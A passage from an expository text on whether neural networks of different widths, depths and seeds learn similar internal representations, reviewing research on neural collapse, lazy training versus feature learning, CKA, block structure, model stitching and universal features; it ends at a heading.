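Real networks don't collapse completely, especially on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer ResNet collapsed on the training images of CIFAR-10 but not on the test images. It also describes cases where more collapse in training went along with worse results on test images or on a new task. Two networks might therefore represent their training photographs identically and still arrange new photographs of dogs differently.

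Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer, so their result doesn't cover earlier ones. One network could use fur to recognize dogs in its earlier layers and another could use outlines, and both could still map all the training images of dogs to a single point in the last layer.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about earlier layers in networks of the same design. Suppose two such networks have the same outputs, and in each network the layers after some hidden layer barely change the distances between photographs. Then going forward through one network's later layers and back through the other's maps one hidden layer to the other, also with little change in distances. A map that nearly preserves all distances is nearly a rotation, reflection or shift, so the two hidden layers are nearly the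 same up to such a change.

If the later layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the remaining mismatch is at most a constant times √(2L + L²). That root is already 0.14 when L is 0.01, and 1.7 when L is 1. Nelson and colleagues say that the condition is hard to test, though they cite evidence that common training methods push networks towards it. Neural collapse, which makes the last hidden layers of different networks alike, pushes networks away from it. Layers that bring all dogs together at one point shrink the distance between a husky and a poodle to almost nothing, and the theorem then gives little reason to expect the layers before them to be alike.

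### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Dog/no-dog labeling is a very easy task. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) proposed that, for networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions must be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. They used it to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, but the argument applies equally to two artificial networks.

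Suppose networks A, B and C must also output x₁ − x₂, a crude measure of pose, since a dog facing away shows its ears but not its snout. A cannot do this, because its single hidden unit contains only the sum. B can, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, and C can by using its previously unused unit. Any linear network that produces both scores must encode both x₁ and x₂, so linear regression can predict its hidden layer from that of any other such network. CKA can still vary, because C's second unit can be as large as before.

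The same logic applies to the identifiability theorem. Suppose two networks must each identify a dog's breed from 100 options, its pose from 8 and its position in the picture from 25. If they give equal probabilities for all three answers, each photograph provides up to 99 + 7 + 24 = 130 independent equations, compared with one for "dog or not". That is enough to determine a last hidden layer of 50 neurons up to a linear map. In a layer of 5,000 neurons, at least 4,870 dimensions would still be free, so a harder task constrains the small network much more than the large one.

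*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves a related result about which tasks are informative. Two representations count as similar with respect to a task if, once either is known, the other adds no information about the correct answer. If they are similar for breed, pose and position, they are also similar for any question whose answer follows from these, because a representation that adds nothing about the breed cannot add anything about a fact that the breed determines. The reverse is not true, because two layers can both contain everything relevant to "dog or not" even when only one of them distinguishes breeds.

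Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader ones, by stitching layers of different networks together. The stitched networks preserved accuracy on the 20 broad classes at least as well as on the 100 narrow ones, apart from rare exceptions that they attribute to noise in training. All the original networks had learned the 100 narrow classes, so the experiment shows that a harder task is a stricter test of likeness, not that training on a harder task makes networks more alike. The definition also concerns only what information a layer contains, not how the layer arranges it.

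*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) presents the most ambitious version of the argument, turning the contravariance principle into theorems about individual neurons. The first theorem applies to two networks whose pre-activation values are linearly related at two successive layers. ReLU bends each neuron's response where its total input crosses zero, and an invertible linear map cannot move or remove a bend. If one network's responses bend where the ear score or the snout score crosses zero, the other's must bend in the same places. In a rotated layer, where neurons mix ears and snout, the responses would bend along diagonals instead. Neurons that matter for the task must therefore match one to one, apart from their scale.

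Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of such neurons that a layer needs to perform it. In a layer of d neurons, at least m/d of them must have a counterpart in the other network. If "dog or not" requires 10 neurons and the more detailed task requires 40, the guaranteed share in a layer of 50 rises from 20% to 80%.

Their second theorem shows that if two networks' final layers are linearly related and both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no neuron is redundant, then their neurons match in every earlier layer too, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings. The proof writes each layer's activations as a sum of nonlinear functions of the previous layer's activations, and shows that two minimal sums can be equal only if their terms are the same. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are a partial exception because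 the main stream of activations passed between layers has no preferred neurons, although parts of the computation within each layer do.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks that solve hard tasks is probably inevitable, but they say researchers still have to establish whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weight settings. They also reproduce measurements from two networks similar to AlexNet that differ only in their seed. At each layer, the two networks were close to linearly related before the activation function but much less so after it. If every neuron in one network matched a neuron in the other up to a positive scale, the linear relation would also hold after the activation function, so the neurons don't seem to match one to one.

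The minimality requirement is an even bigger problem for comparisons across sizes. The second theorem excludes networks with duplicated or unused neurons, which allowed hidden layers to vary so much without changing the outputs. If a network with 50 neurons per layer computes a function with no redundant neurons, one with 5,000 per layer that computes the same function will generally have some. A researcher could remove these and compare what remains, but the theorem doesn't apply to the large network as trained.

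A demanding task may have more than one solution, even for networks of the same size. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks for solutions other than the simple ones that training normally reaches in recurrent networks, which process inputs over time.

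## Whether very wide networks learn features at all

Width can also change a representation by affecting training. Under one standard way of setting the starting weights and the learning rate (the size of each gradient step), hidden activations change less during training in wider networks. A very wide dog detector could then fit every training photograph with hidden features that are still almost random, while a narrow one developed detectors for ears and snouts. Researchers call it lazy training when hidden features barely change, and feature learning when they change substantially.

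### Why a wide layer needs only small changes

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and, for simplicity, a single input number x:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σᵢ vᵢφ(hᵢ), with hᵢ = uᵢx

Here φ is the activation function, and the starting weights uᵢ and vᵢ are random numbers of typical size 1. The n terms have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √n. Dividing by √n therefore keeps the untrained network's output from growing with n.

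Now take one step of gradient descent on one example, with learning rate η. Let e be the slope of the loss with respect to the output, which is large when the answer is badly wrong, and let φ′ be the slope of φ. The step on the weights uᵢ changes each neuron's total by

Δhᵢ = −ηe × vᵢφ′(hᵢ)x² / √n

This shrinks as the layer gets wider. But the combined effect on the output is about

Δf = (1/√n) × Σᵢ vᵢφ′(hᵢ)Δhᵢ = −ηe × (1/n) × Σᵢ vᵢ²φ′(hᵢ)²x²

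which is an average over neurons and doesn't shrink. Every neuron moves in the direction that reduces the error, so the small changes add up instead of cancelling. If all the other factors are about 1, each activation changes by about 0.14 in a layer of 50 neurons and 0.014 in a layer of 5,000, but the output changes by about 1 in both. The calculation is a simplified version of one by Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*.

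### The neural tangent kernel

When the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀ describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ gⱼ(x) × (θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)

The number gⱼ(x) measures how much the output for photograph x changes when weight j moves slightly from its random starting value. It can depend on the pixels in a complicated way, but training doesn't alter it. The gⱼ(x) therefore act as a long list of fixed features, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output.

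Multiplying these numbers for two photographs and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x)gⱼ(x′)

A gradient step on photograph x′ changes the output for photograph x by about −ηe × K(x, x′), where η is the learning rate, e is the error on x′ and K is the kernel. If K is large for a spaniel and a beagle, training on the spaniel also raises the beagle's dog score. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training, so two breeds that initially had little effect on each other can come to share features. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training and depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the spread of its starting weights.

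Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, as the width n grows, the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, given squared error and a small enough learning rate. They also measured how far the weights moved in networks with three hidden layers, trained for about 131,000 steps on 128 images of digits. The relative change in the first and last layers of weights shrank as 1/√n, and the change in the weights between hidden layers shrank as 1/n.

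### A dog detector with random features

A dog detector trained in the lazy regime would have a very large number of neurons, each responding to some arbitrary pattern much as it did before training. No neuron would become a floppy-ear detector. The network would recognize dogs by combining many weak, accidental correlations between these patterns and dogs.

Such a network would still do more than learn new outgoing weights for a random layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the fixed features gⱼ(x) include the effects of changing hidden weights, so they are richer than the random activations alone. Jacot and colleagues also point out that the lower layers collectively contribute to learning, even though the change in each activation vanishes.

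*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines features so that they can change even in the lazy regime. Features can also change in this regime if any direction in a layer counts as one. The dog score, for example, is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, and it changes substantially during training. But this direction's share of the layer's activity shrinks toward zero as the layer gets wider, so a very wide layer as a whole looks the same as it did before training. For networks with one hidden layer, *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) reports that training in the lazy infinite-width limit leaves the separation between classes (dogs and cats, say) unchanged in the hidden layer.

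This makes similarity scores hard to interpret. Yang and Hu show that the inner products between the activations for different inputs, divided by the width, also stay at their starting values. In a very wide layer, these values hardly depend on the seed, because the randomness averages out over the neurons. Two very wide lazy dog detectors of the same design would therefore have a CKA close to 1, but so would two untrained networks of that design. A narrow network that had learned ear and snout detectors could have a much lower CKA with either of the wide detectors. In that case, step 4 of the inference, from networks of equal size to networks of different sizes, would fail because of width alone.

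Yang and Hu proved that, in the lazy limit, hidden layers trained on one task are no better than random ones as a starting point for another. They illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word. In the lazy limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in networks that learned features, cities and states separated, and more clearly as width increased.

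### Scalings that keep features changing

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that lazy training, in which the weights barely change, comes from how a network's output is scaled rather than from the network's size. If the output starts near zero, multiplying it by a large constant lets the network fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so even a narrow network can become lazy.

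The reverse adjustment prevents a wide network from becoming lazy. In the mean-field scaling, the sum in the first formula is divided by n instead of √n, and the learning rate is n times as large. The two factors of n cancel in the change to each neuron:

Δhᵢ = −(ηn)e × vᵢφ′(hᵢ)x² / n = −ηe × vᵢφ′(hᵢ)x²

| Width | Change per neuron, lazy scaling | Change per neuron, mean-field scaling | Change in output, either scaling |
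|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 1 | about 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 1 | about 1 |
| 500,000 | 0.0014 | 1 | about 1 |

Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on an artificial task where networks learned to imitate a small network with three hidden neurons. Wide networks did poorly on new inputs with the lazy scaling, but their error stayed close to zero with the mean-field scaling.

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu introduced the maximal-update parametrization, or µP, which is equivalent to the mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Compared with the usual scaling, µP divides the output by an extra √n and gives the first layer larger updates. Every layer then changes as much as it can without its activations growing without bound as the width increases. Yang and Hu also proved that, within a broad family of scalings, any scaling that keeps the network stable and lets its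 output change has an infinite-width limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The theorem assumes particular smooth activation functions and a number of training steps that doesn't grow with width.

Training on the task would shape the neurons in a wide dog detector with µP. In the theory of this limit, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a single distribution, and training changes that distribution. Suppose 4% of the draws respond to floppy ears after training. A layer of 50 neurons would then have about two ear detectors, and a layer of 5,000 would have about 200. The wide layer would be a larger sample of the same kinds of neurons, so the two layers would have similar inner products between photographs. But a feature that appeared in only one neuron in 1,000 would probably be missing from the narrow layer.

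### The same network at different widths

Whether real networks are wide enough for this picture to apply is an empirical question. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of different widths but the same design, all using µP. The image networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images. The language models were transformers trained mainly on text from Wikitext-103. Most of the networks trained on each example only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize the training set.

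On CIFAR-5m, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer nearly matched the loss of much wider ones throughout training. (A channel is roughly an image network's equivalent of a neuron, applied at every position in the picture.) On ImageNet, a width of about 512 was enough to match wider networks this closely for four passes through the data, while Wikitext-103 required about 4,000 for one pass. These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

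The agreement extended to individual predictions, which is stronger evidence than equal accuracy would be. For a given test image, a network's score for the correct label approached the widest network's score as width increased, and the average difference over the test set shrank steadily.

Internal representations also converged as networks got wider. Before training, the neurons' summed inputs for an image followed a bell curve. Training on CIFAR-5m changed the distribution's shape in nearly the same way at every large width. As width increased, the inner products between image representations became more alike across networks, and CKA similarity to the widest network rose. In the transformers, attention patterns between words converged too. Training had visibly changed the ResNets' features, so their similarity can't be left over from their random initialization. However, some of these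 comparisons averaged the inner products over several seeds, which hides differences between individual networks.

On the harder tasks, narrow networks kept up with wide ones early in training and then fell behind, and the narrower they were, the sooner they fell behind. Vyas and colleagues traced part of the gap to random variation between seeds, which is larger in narrow networks. Averaging the outputs of many networks can remove this variation, but a single wide network still outperformed an average of many narrow ones, so narrow networks must also share a systematic disadvantage. An analysis of tangent kernels suggests that this is because, in narrow networks, more of the task depends on patterns that the kernel learns slowly.

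Repeated training on the same examples weakened the agreement further. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks many times over on 200,000 images, even very wide networks still differed in their training errors, although their errors on new images converged. When half the labels were deliberately wrong, some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones.

These results all depend on the scaling. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues matched µP and the lazy scaling at a width of 128, then widened the networks. With the lazy scaling, wider networks learned more slowly and their kernels adapted less to the task. With µP, wider networks learned slightly faster, and networks of different widths stayed much more alike.

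### Networks as people train them

Most networks don't use µP. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the standard scaling as still dominant in practice. This scaling gives the starting weights a variance of about 1/n and uses one learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu showed that the learning rate must then shrink as 1/n to keep the outputs from growing without limit, and that such a small rate makes the network lazy. On this theory, most very large networks should hardly learn features.

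The best evidence that practical networks can be lazy comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained a ResNet with 1,024 channels per layer on all of CIFAR-10, and its outputs and accuracy closely followed those of its linear approximation. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate this way. But their experiments used small learning rates, and the approximation became less accurate as the training set grew.

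Chizat and colleagues found that networks are much less accurate after lazy training than after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG network classified 89.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Lazy training may be able to do somewhat better than this, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, and a specially designed one in another study reached 77.4%, though that is still well below the results of ordinary training.

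*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the standard scaling works better than the theory predicts. With squared error, the correction at each step is proportional to the output minus the target, so a huge output causes a huge correction and training breaks down. Classifiers usually minimize cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The correction to each label's score is then its predicted probability minus 1 if the label is correct, or minus 0 if it isn't, so its size never exceeds 1. A raw score of 1,000 for "dog" is therefore no more disruptive than a score of 20.

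Cross-entropy loss allows a larger learning rate than squared error, one that can shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n as the width n grows. Haas and colleagues proved that, with this larger learning rate, the hidden layers after the first continue to learn features at any width. They tested simple networks up to 16,384 neurons wide and language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With plain gradient descent, the largest usable learning rate shrank roughly as predicted, as 1/√n for cross-entropy and 1/n for squared error.

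The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible. The lazy limit describes very wide networks well when they use the standard scaling and small learning rates, especially if they minimize squared error. The classifiers and language models that people use minimize cross-entropy with learning rates as large as training allows, so the limit describes them poorly, and size alone doesn't prevent a large dog detector from learning features such as ears and snouts.

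Under the standard scaling, what a layer learns could still depend on width. In Haas and colleagues' analysis, changes to the first layer's activations shrink in inverse proportion to width even when later layers learn normally, so a very wide dog detector might keep nearly random filters in its first layer, while a narrow one learns to detect edges there. Their definition of feature learning includes any change that doesn't vanish as width grows, and they acknowledge that such changes needn't produce useful features.

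Much less is known about depth. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) describes the theory of feature learning as less complete for depth than for width, and Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths, not different depths. A large dog detector usually has more and wider layers than a small one, and the agreement across widths doesn't show which layers in the two networks should match.

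## Image classifiers of different width and depth compared

Between 2015 and 2022, several groups compared the hidden layers of trained image classifiers, and some varied depth as well as width. Most of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and even the largest are small by current standards. The natural baseline is a pair of networks that differ only in their random seed. If their hidden layers don't match, a mismatch between a small network and a large one isn't necessarily due to size.

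### Two seeds at one size

For each neuron in one of their four networks, Li and colleagues looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most closely with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched neurons reached only about 0.3. They concluded that some features form reliably in every network and others don't.

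They also tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. The table gives the results for the five convolutional layers, which apply the same neurons at every position in the image.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 | Lowest prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.34 |
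| 3 | 63% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.44 |

With the strongest penalty, the error was about 0.5 in every layer, and the best predictions for layers 3 to 5 only modestly improved on that. In the first two layers, a few neurons (on average 4.7 in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2) were often enough to predict one in the other network. Some of the mismatch in these layers may come from how the networks divide features among neurons. For example, if one network uses six neurons for human faces and another uses five, a one-to-one pairing leaves one neuron without a partner. For the later layers, Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks really differed or the fitting procedure had failed.

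Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, applied a stricter test to groups of neurons. Two groups match if every neuron in each is close to a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. To find the largest match, an algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any that aren't close to a weighted sum of those left in the other layer. It stops when there are none left to remove, and the score is the share of neurons that remain.

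Wang and colleagues trained five networks for each of several VGG and ResNet designs. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the scores were almost zero. Layers near the input and output often scored higher, which the researchers attribute to the networks sharing the same photographs and labels. Even in these layers, they found few small groups of neurons that matched on their own.

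The scores may be low partly because the test is all or nothing. If it tolerates an error of up to 30% of the length of a neuron's list of activations, a neuron with an error of 31% fails, even though the weighted sum accounts for about 90% of its squared activations. Each removal also leaves fewer neurons to reproduce the rest, so one near miss can cause other neurons to fail. Wang and colleagues ask whether the networks learn different representations or the measure is a poor one.

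Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, tested similarity measures on ten copies of a ten-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. With a good measure, layer 4 of one copy, for example, should score as most similar to layer 4 of another. CKA matched the correct layers 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%, while no version of canonical correlation analysis exceeded 15.1%. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

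CKA's success shows that these networks have corresponding layers, but those layers may match only in part. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks agreed mainly on the directions in which activations varied most, which were far fewer than the neurons. The last hidden layer had 64 neurons but only about 10 shared directions, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. This could reconcile the three studies. Networks with different seeds share the strongest directions, which CKA emphasizes, but differ in many of the others, which count heavily in a test that requires every neuron to match.

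### Whether wider networks are more alike

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that wider networks trained on CIFAR-10 resembled each other more than narrower ones did. They trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the standard width to seven times it, and compared the networks within each group. They used a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

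The wider groups were also more accurate. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96. Since width, accuracy and similarity all rose together, the experiment doesn't show whether width makes networks more similar directly or only by making them more accurate.

Other experiments by Morcos and colleagues show that a good fit to the training data isn't enough to make networks alike. They trained some networks on the same randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. These networks had almost no training error, but their later layers were no more similar to each other than to those of networks trained on the true labels. In another experiment, 200 networks of the same design formed five clusters of similar representations, and the clusters corresponded to the networks' learning rates.

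Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with width using CKA. Similarity between networks of equal width approached 1 as the width increased, and early layers became highly similar at smaller widths than later layers did. Without this result, the finding about width would be weak, because Morcos and colleagues' measure identified the right layer only 11.1% of the time in the later check.

The comparison across widths matters more for step 4 of the inference. Kornblith and colleagues found that the wider a network was, the more similar it was to the widest network, but networks were generally still more similar to others of their own width. Vyas and colleagues later found that networks trained with µP also gradually approached the widest network as width increased.

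Kornblith and colleagues also found that the additional layers in deeper networks seemed to fit between the layers of a shallower network rather than follow them. But when they repeated the layers of a simple convolutional network eight times, more than half of the network closely resembled its last layer. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped improving from layer to layer less than halfway through the network, and the full network was less accurate than shallower versions.

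### Block structure in large networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith varied the width and depth of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of standard width with 32 to 164 layers, and networks with 14 to 38 layers that were up to ten times as wide. They then computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network.

In the widest and deepest networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. These layers appear as a bright square on a chart of the CKA scores, so Nguyen and colleagues call the pattern block structure. It usually occurred in the later layers.

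When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same designs on smaller portions of the data, narrower and shallower networks developed blocks too. Blocks therefore seem to form when a network is large relative to its training set, so a network with no block after training on a large set of photographs might develop one if trained on a small set.

Within a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activations, and it stays nearly the same from layer to layer. Another way of writing CKA shows why this leads to high scores:

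CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the amount of variation along direction i in one layer, and uᵢ lists the photographs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1. The symbols μⱼ and vⱼ mean the same for the other layer. If λ₁ and μ₁ are much larger than the rest, CKA is approximately (u₁ · v₁)², so it depends almost entirely on whether the two dominant directions agree. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant direction from every layer, the block almost disappeared.

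The layers in a block also contribute little to the task. In networks without a block, simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations became steadily more accurate from layer to layer, but inside a block they hardly improved. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of a block's layers with little loss of accuracy.

They then compared separate networks. Networks without a block that had similar accuracy also had similar representations at the same proportional depth, even when their widths and depths differed. For example, a layer halfway through a shallow, wide network broadly corresponded to one halfway through a deep, narrow network. Representations inside a block were very different from those in any other network, even one of the same design with a different random seed. Layers outside the block still showed some similarity across seeds.

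This seems to contradict the finding that wider networks are more alike. One possible explanation is that the networks in the earlier studies weren't large enough for their training data to develop a block. In any case, a low CKA inside a block doesn't mean that two networks have nothing in common there. Suppose that in each of two layers, one direction accounts for 80% of the variation, and 100 others account for 0.2% each. The layers share all 100 of the weaker directions, but their dominant directions are unrelated. Then

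CKA = (100 × 0.002²) / (0.8² + 100 × 0.002²) = 0.0004 / 0.6404 ≈ 0.0006

The score is practically zero, although 100 of the 101 directions are the same.

### The photographs that cause the block

The dominant direction depended on a small number of photographs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, looked at where each test photograph falls along this direction in 164-layer ResNets. Most photographs had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. The photographs with large values had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed.

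To confirm that the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues replaced entire photographs with the colour of their top left pixel. Plain blue images activated the first network more strongly than the original photographs, while plain white ones had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

They then left out the 10% of photographs with the largest values and recomputed CKA. The block disappeared in all three networks they tested, and for one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. Much of what made each large network's representation unique was therefore its strong response to a particular kind of background.

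When Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on any layer in which one direction accounted for more than 20% of the variation, the block disappeared without any loss of accuracy. Randomly altering the colours of the training images weakened the block. Starting from a network already trained on other data also weakened it, although the largest network still had a block.

Leaving out photographs removes the similarity between layers of the same network, but it doesn't show that two networks represent the remaining photographs similarly. The changes to training are better evidence of that, because several of them also made networks with different seeds more similar. These results come from large networks trained on fairly small datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues say that larger and more varied datasets need separate study.

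### Different errors at the same accuracy

Wide and deep networks also differ in which photographs they get wrong. In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 networks with 14 layers and double width, and 100 with 62 layers and standard width, on CIFAR-10. Both groups averaged about 94.1% accuracy. For each test photograph, the researchers compared the share of wide networks that classified it correctly with the share of deep networks that did. The shares differed much more between wide and deep networks than between two groups of 100 deep networks, so variation between random seeds can't explain the difference.

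For ImageNet, they modified one part of a ResNet-50, either adding layers to make an 83-layer network or making that part 2.8 times as wide. Average accuracy was 78.00% for the deep version and 77.97% for the wide one, but accuracy differed significantly for 419 of the 1,000 classes. Chance alone would produce about 50 such differences at the threshold they used.

| Group of ImageNet classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
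|---|---|---|
| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The wide networks were slightly better at recognizing scenes such as seashores and libraries, and the deep ones were slightly better at consumer goods. For dogs, there was no significant difference on average (p = 0.48), but differences between the 118 dog classes could cancel out, for instance if wide networks are better at recognizing huskies and deep ones at recognizing poodles. A photograph's class explained only 11% of the variation in how the two designs differed on individual photographs, so most of the disagreement was within classes.

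These results are about outputs, so they are relevant to step 2 of the inference, not step 3. They show that width and depth affect which function a network learns, even when overall accuracy is the same. The effects on whole groups of classes are small, though, and Nguyen and colleagues needed dozens of networks of each kind to detect them. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets differed only in their seed, yet they gave different predictions for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. For any two individual networks, the seed may therefore affect the predictions more than whether the additional weights were used to add width or depth.

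### Redundant and removable neurons

A wide layer might be little more than a narrow one with spare neurons. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, tested this in networks from a quarter of the standard width to four times it. They counted two kinds of neuron that a network could do without:

- Prunable neurons are those whose removal barely affects the output. Casper and colleagues removed random sets of neurons and estimated how many could go before 20% of the network's answers changed.
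- Redundant neurons are those whose activations are weighted sums of other activations in the same layer. To estimate their number, Casper and colleagues calculated how many directions account for 95% of a layer's variation and subtracted this from the number of neurons.

A neuron can be redundant without being prunable. Suppose we replace a neuron whose outgoing weight is 1 with two copies whose outgoing weights are 10.5 and −9.5. Together, the copies contribute what the original did, and each is redundant because it can be calculated from the other. But removing one without adjusting the other's weight would greatly change the output. A neuron unlike any other in its layer can also be prunable, if its outgoing weight is zero.

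In most of the experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of both prunable and redundant neurons. The exceptions were redundant neurons in Inception-v3 networks and prunable neurons in ResNets trained on random labels. The balance between prunable and redundant neurons also depended on the spread of the random starting weights, so it can differ between networks of the same width.

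The paper's subtitle, *Wider Networks Are Not Really That Wide*, slightly overstates these results. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has 20 redundant ones, and doubling its width multiplies that number by 2.5. The wider layer has 50 redundant neurons and 150 others, up from 80, so 70 of the 100 added neurons are not redundant. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and they found that the numbers of non-redundant and non-prunable neurons also grew with width, but more slowly.

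The counts also don't show what the remaining neurons represent. Casper and colleagues compared each network with a reduced version of itself, not with a narrow network trained separately. A wide network that can be reduced to 50 neurons per layer could still have different features from a network trained with only 50. They also generated images that strongly activated individual neurons and measured how smooth the images were, a rough measure of interpretability. Smoothness differed between narrow and wide networks, but neither kind consistently produced smoother images.

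### Stitching networks together

Stitching gives the most favourable evidence that networks are alike. Bansal and colleagues could swap early layers between networks trained from different seeds with little loss of accuracy, even where CKA was very low. They cite the representations inside Nguyen and colleagues' blocks as an example of such low scores. The two results are compatible because a stitching map can discard a dominant direction that reflects only background colour and pass on the weaker directions that the later layers need.

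Stitching also worked between networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. When Bansal and colleagues joined ImageNet networks of the same design in this way, error rose by no more than five points. CKA between such networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

They also tested the "more is better" prediction and found that early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, as did early layers from networks trained on more data or for longer. CKA between the networks of different width was about 0.7.

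Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that larger networks learn better versions of the same features. It could also mean that larger networks learn additional features. Training the stitching map on the task favours whichever combinations of the wide layer's activations improve accuracy. A wide layer could therefore produce the same gain in accuracy by providing a sharper ear detector or information about paws that the narrow network lacked.

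A more basic criticism is that stitching can succeed between dissimilar layers, as when Hernandez and colleagues joined late layers to much earlier ones. A late layer of an accurate network already separates the classes well, so success near the output may show only that both networks classify accurately.

This explanation is less convincing for early layers, because Bansal and colleagues point out that a linear map can't separate the classes well there. But early joins are a weak test for a different reason, which is that even untrained layers do less damage there, presumably because most of the trained network is still in place. So joins in the middle of a network are probably the most informative.

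Fitting the map to the receiving network's own activations guards against such misleading successes. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* calls this direct matching. A late layer that no longer contains the positions of edges would fail this test if it replaced an early layer that does contain them. However, direct matching can be too strict. If a large network has a block, most of the variation that the map must reproduce comes from a few photographs with, say, blue backgrounds. Another network, in which photographs with white backgrounds dominate the variation instead, could fail the test even if it had everything that the later layers use to recognize a dog.

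## Single features in small and large models

Stitching early layers from a wide network into a narrower one improved the narrower network, but the gain could have come from better versions of the same features, such as a more accurate ear detector, or from additional features, such as a paw detector. To tell which, researchers have to find individual features in both networks and check which ones match.

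### Curve detectors and dog heads

Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the idea that separate networks form the same features, as a deliberately speculative claim. Their main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at one angle. Curve detectors form families that together cover all angles. Olah and colleagues found them in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet, which vary in size from about 7 million to more than 140 million weights. All four also have neurons that respond to the border between a finely patterned area and a smooth one, which often marks the edge of an object.

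Both are simple features from early layers. For the dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues present evidence from InceptionV1 only. They call their evidence for universality "anecdotal" and leave open whether only low-level features are universal.

It is also hard to tell whether two features match, because different features can have strongly correlated activations. For example, a fur detector in a small network and a detector for whole dog bodies in a large one would both be active for most photographs of dogs. Olah and colleagues therefore want researchers to establish what a feature responds to in each network before calling two features the same. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, they generated images that activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and rotated real curves until one detector stopped responding and the next one started. They also worked out from the weights how the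 network builds the detectors. Researchers comparing thousands of features rely mostly on correlation, because they cannot do this much work on each one.

### Olah's conjecture

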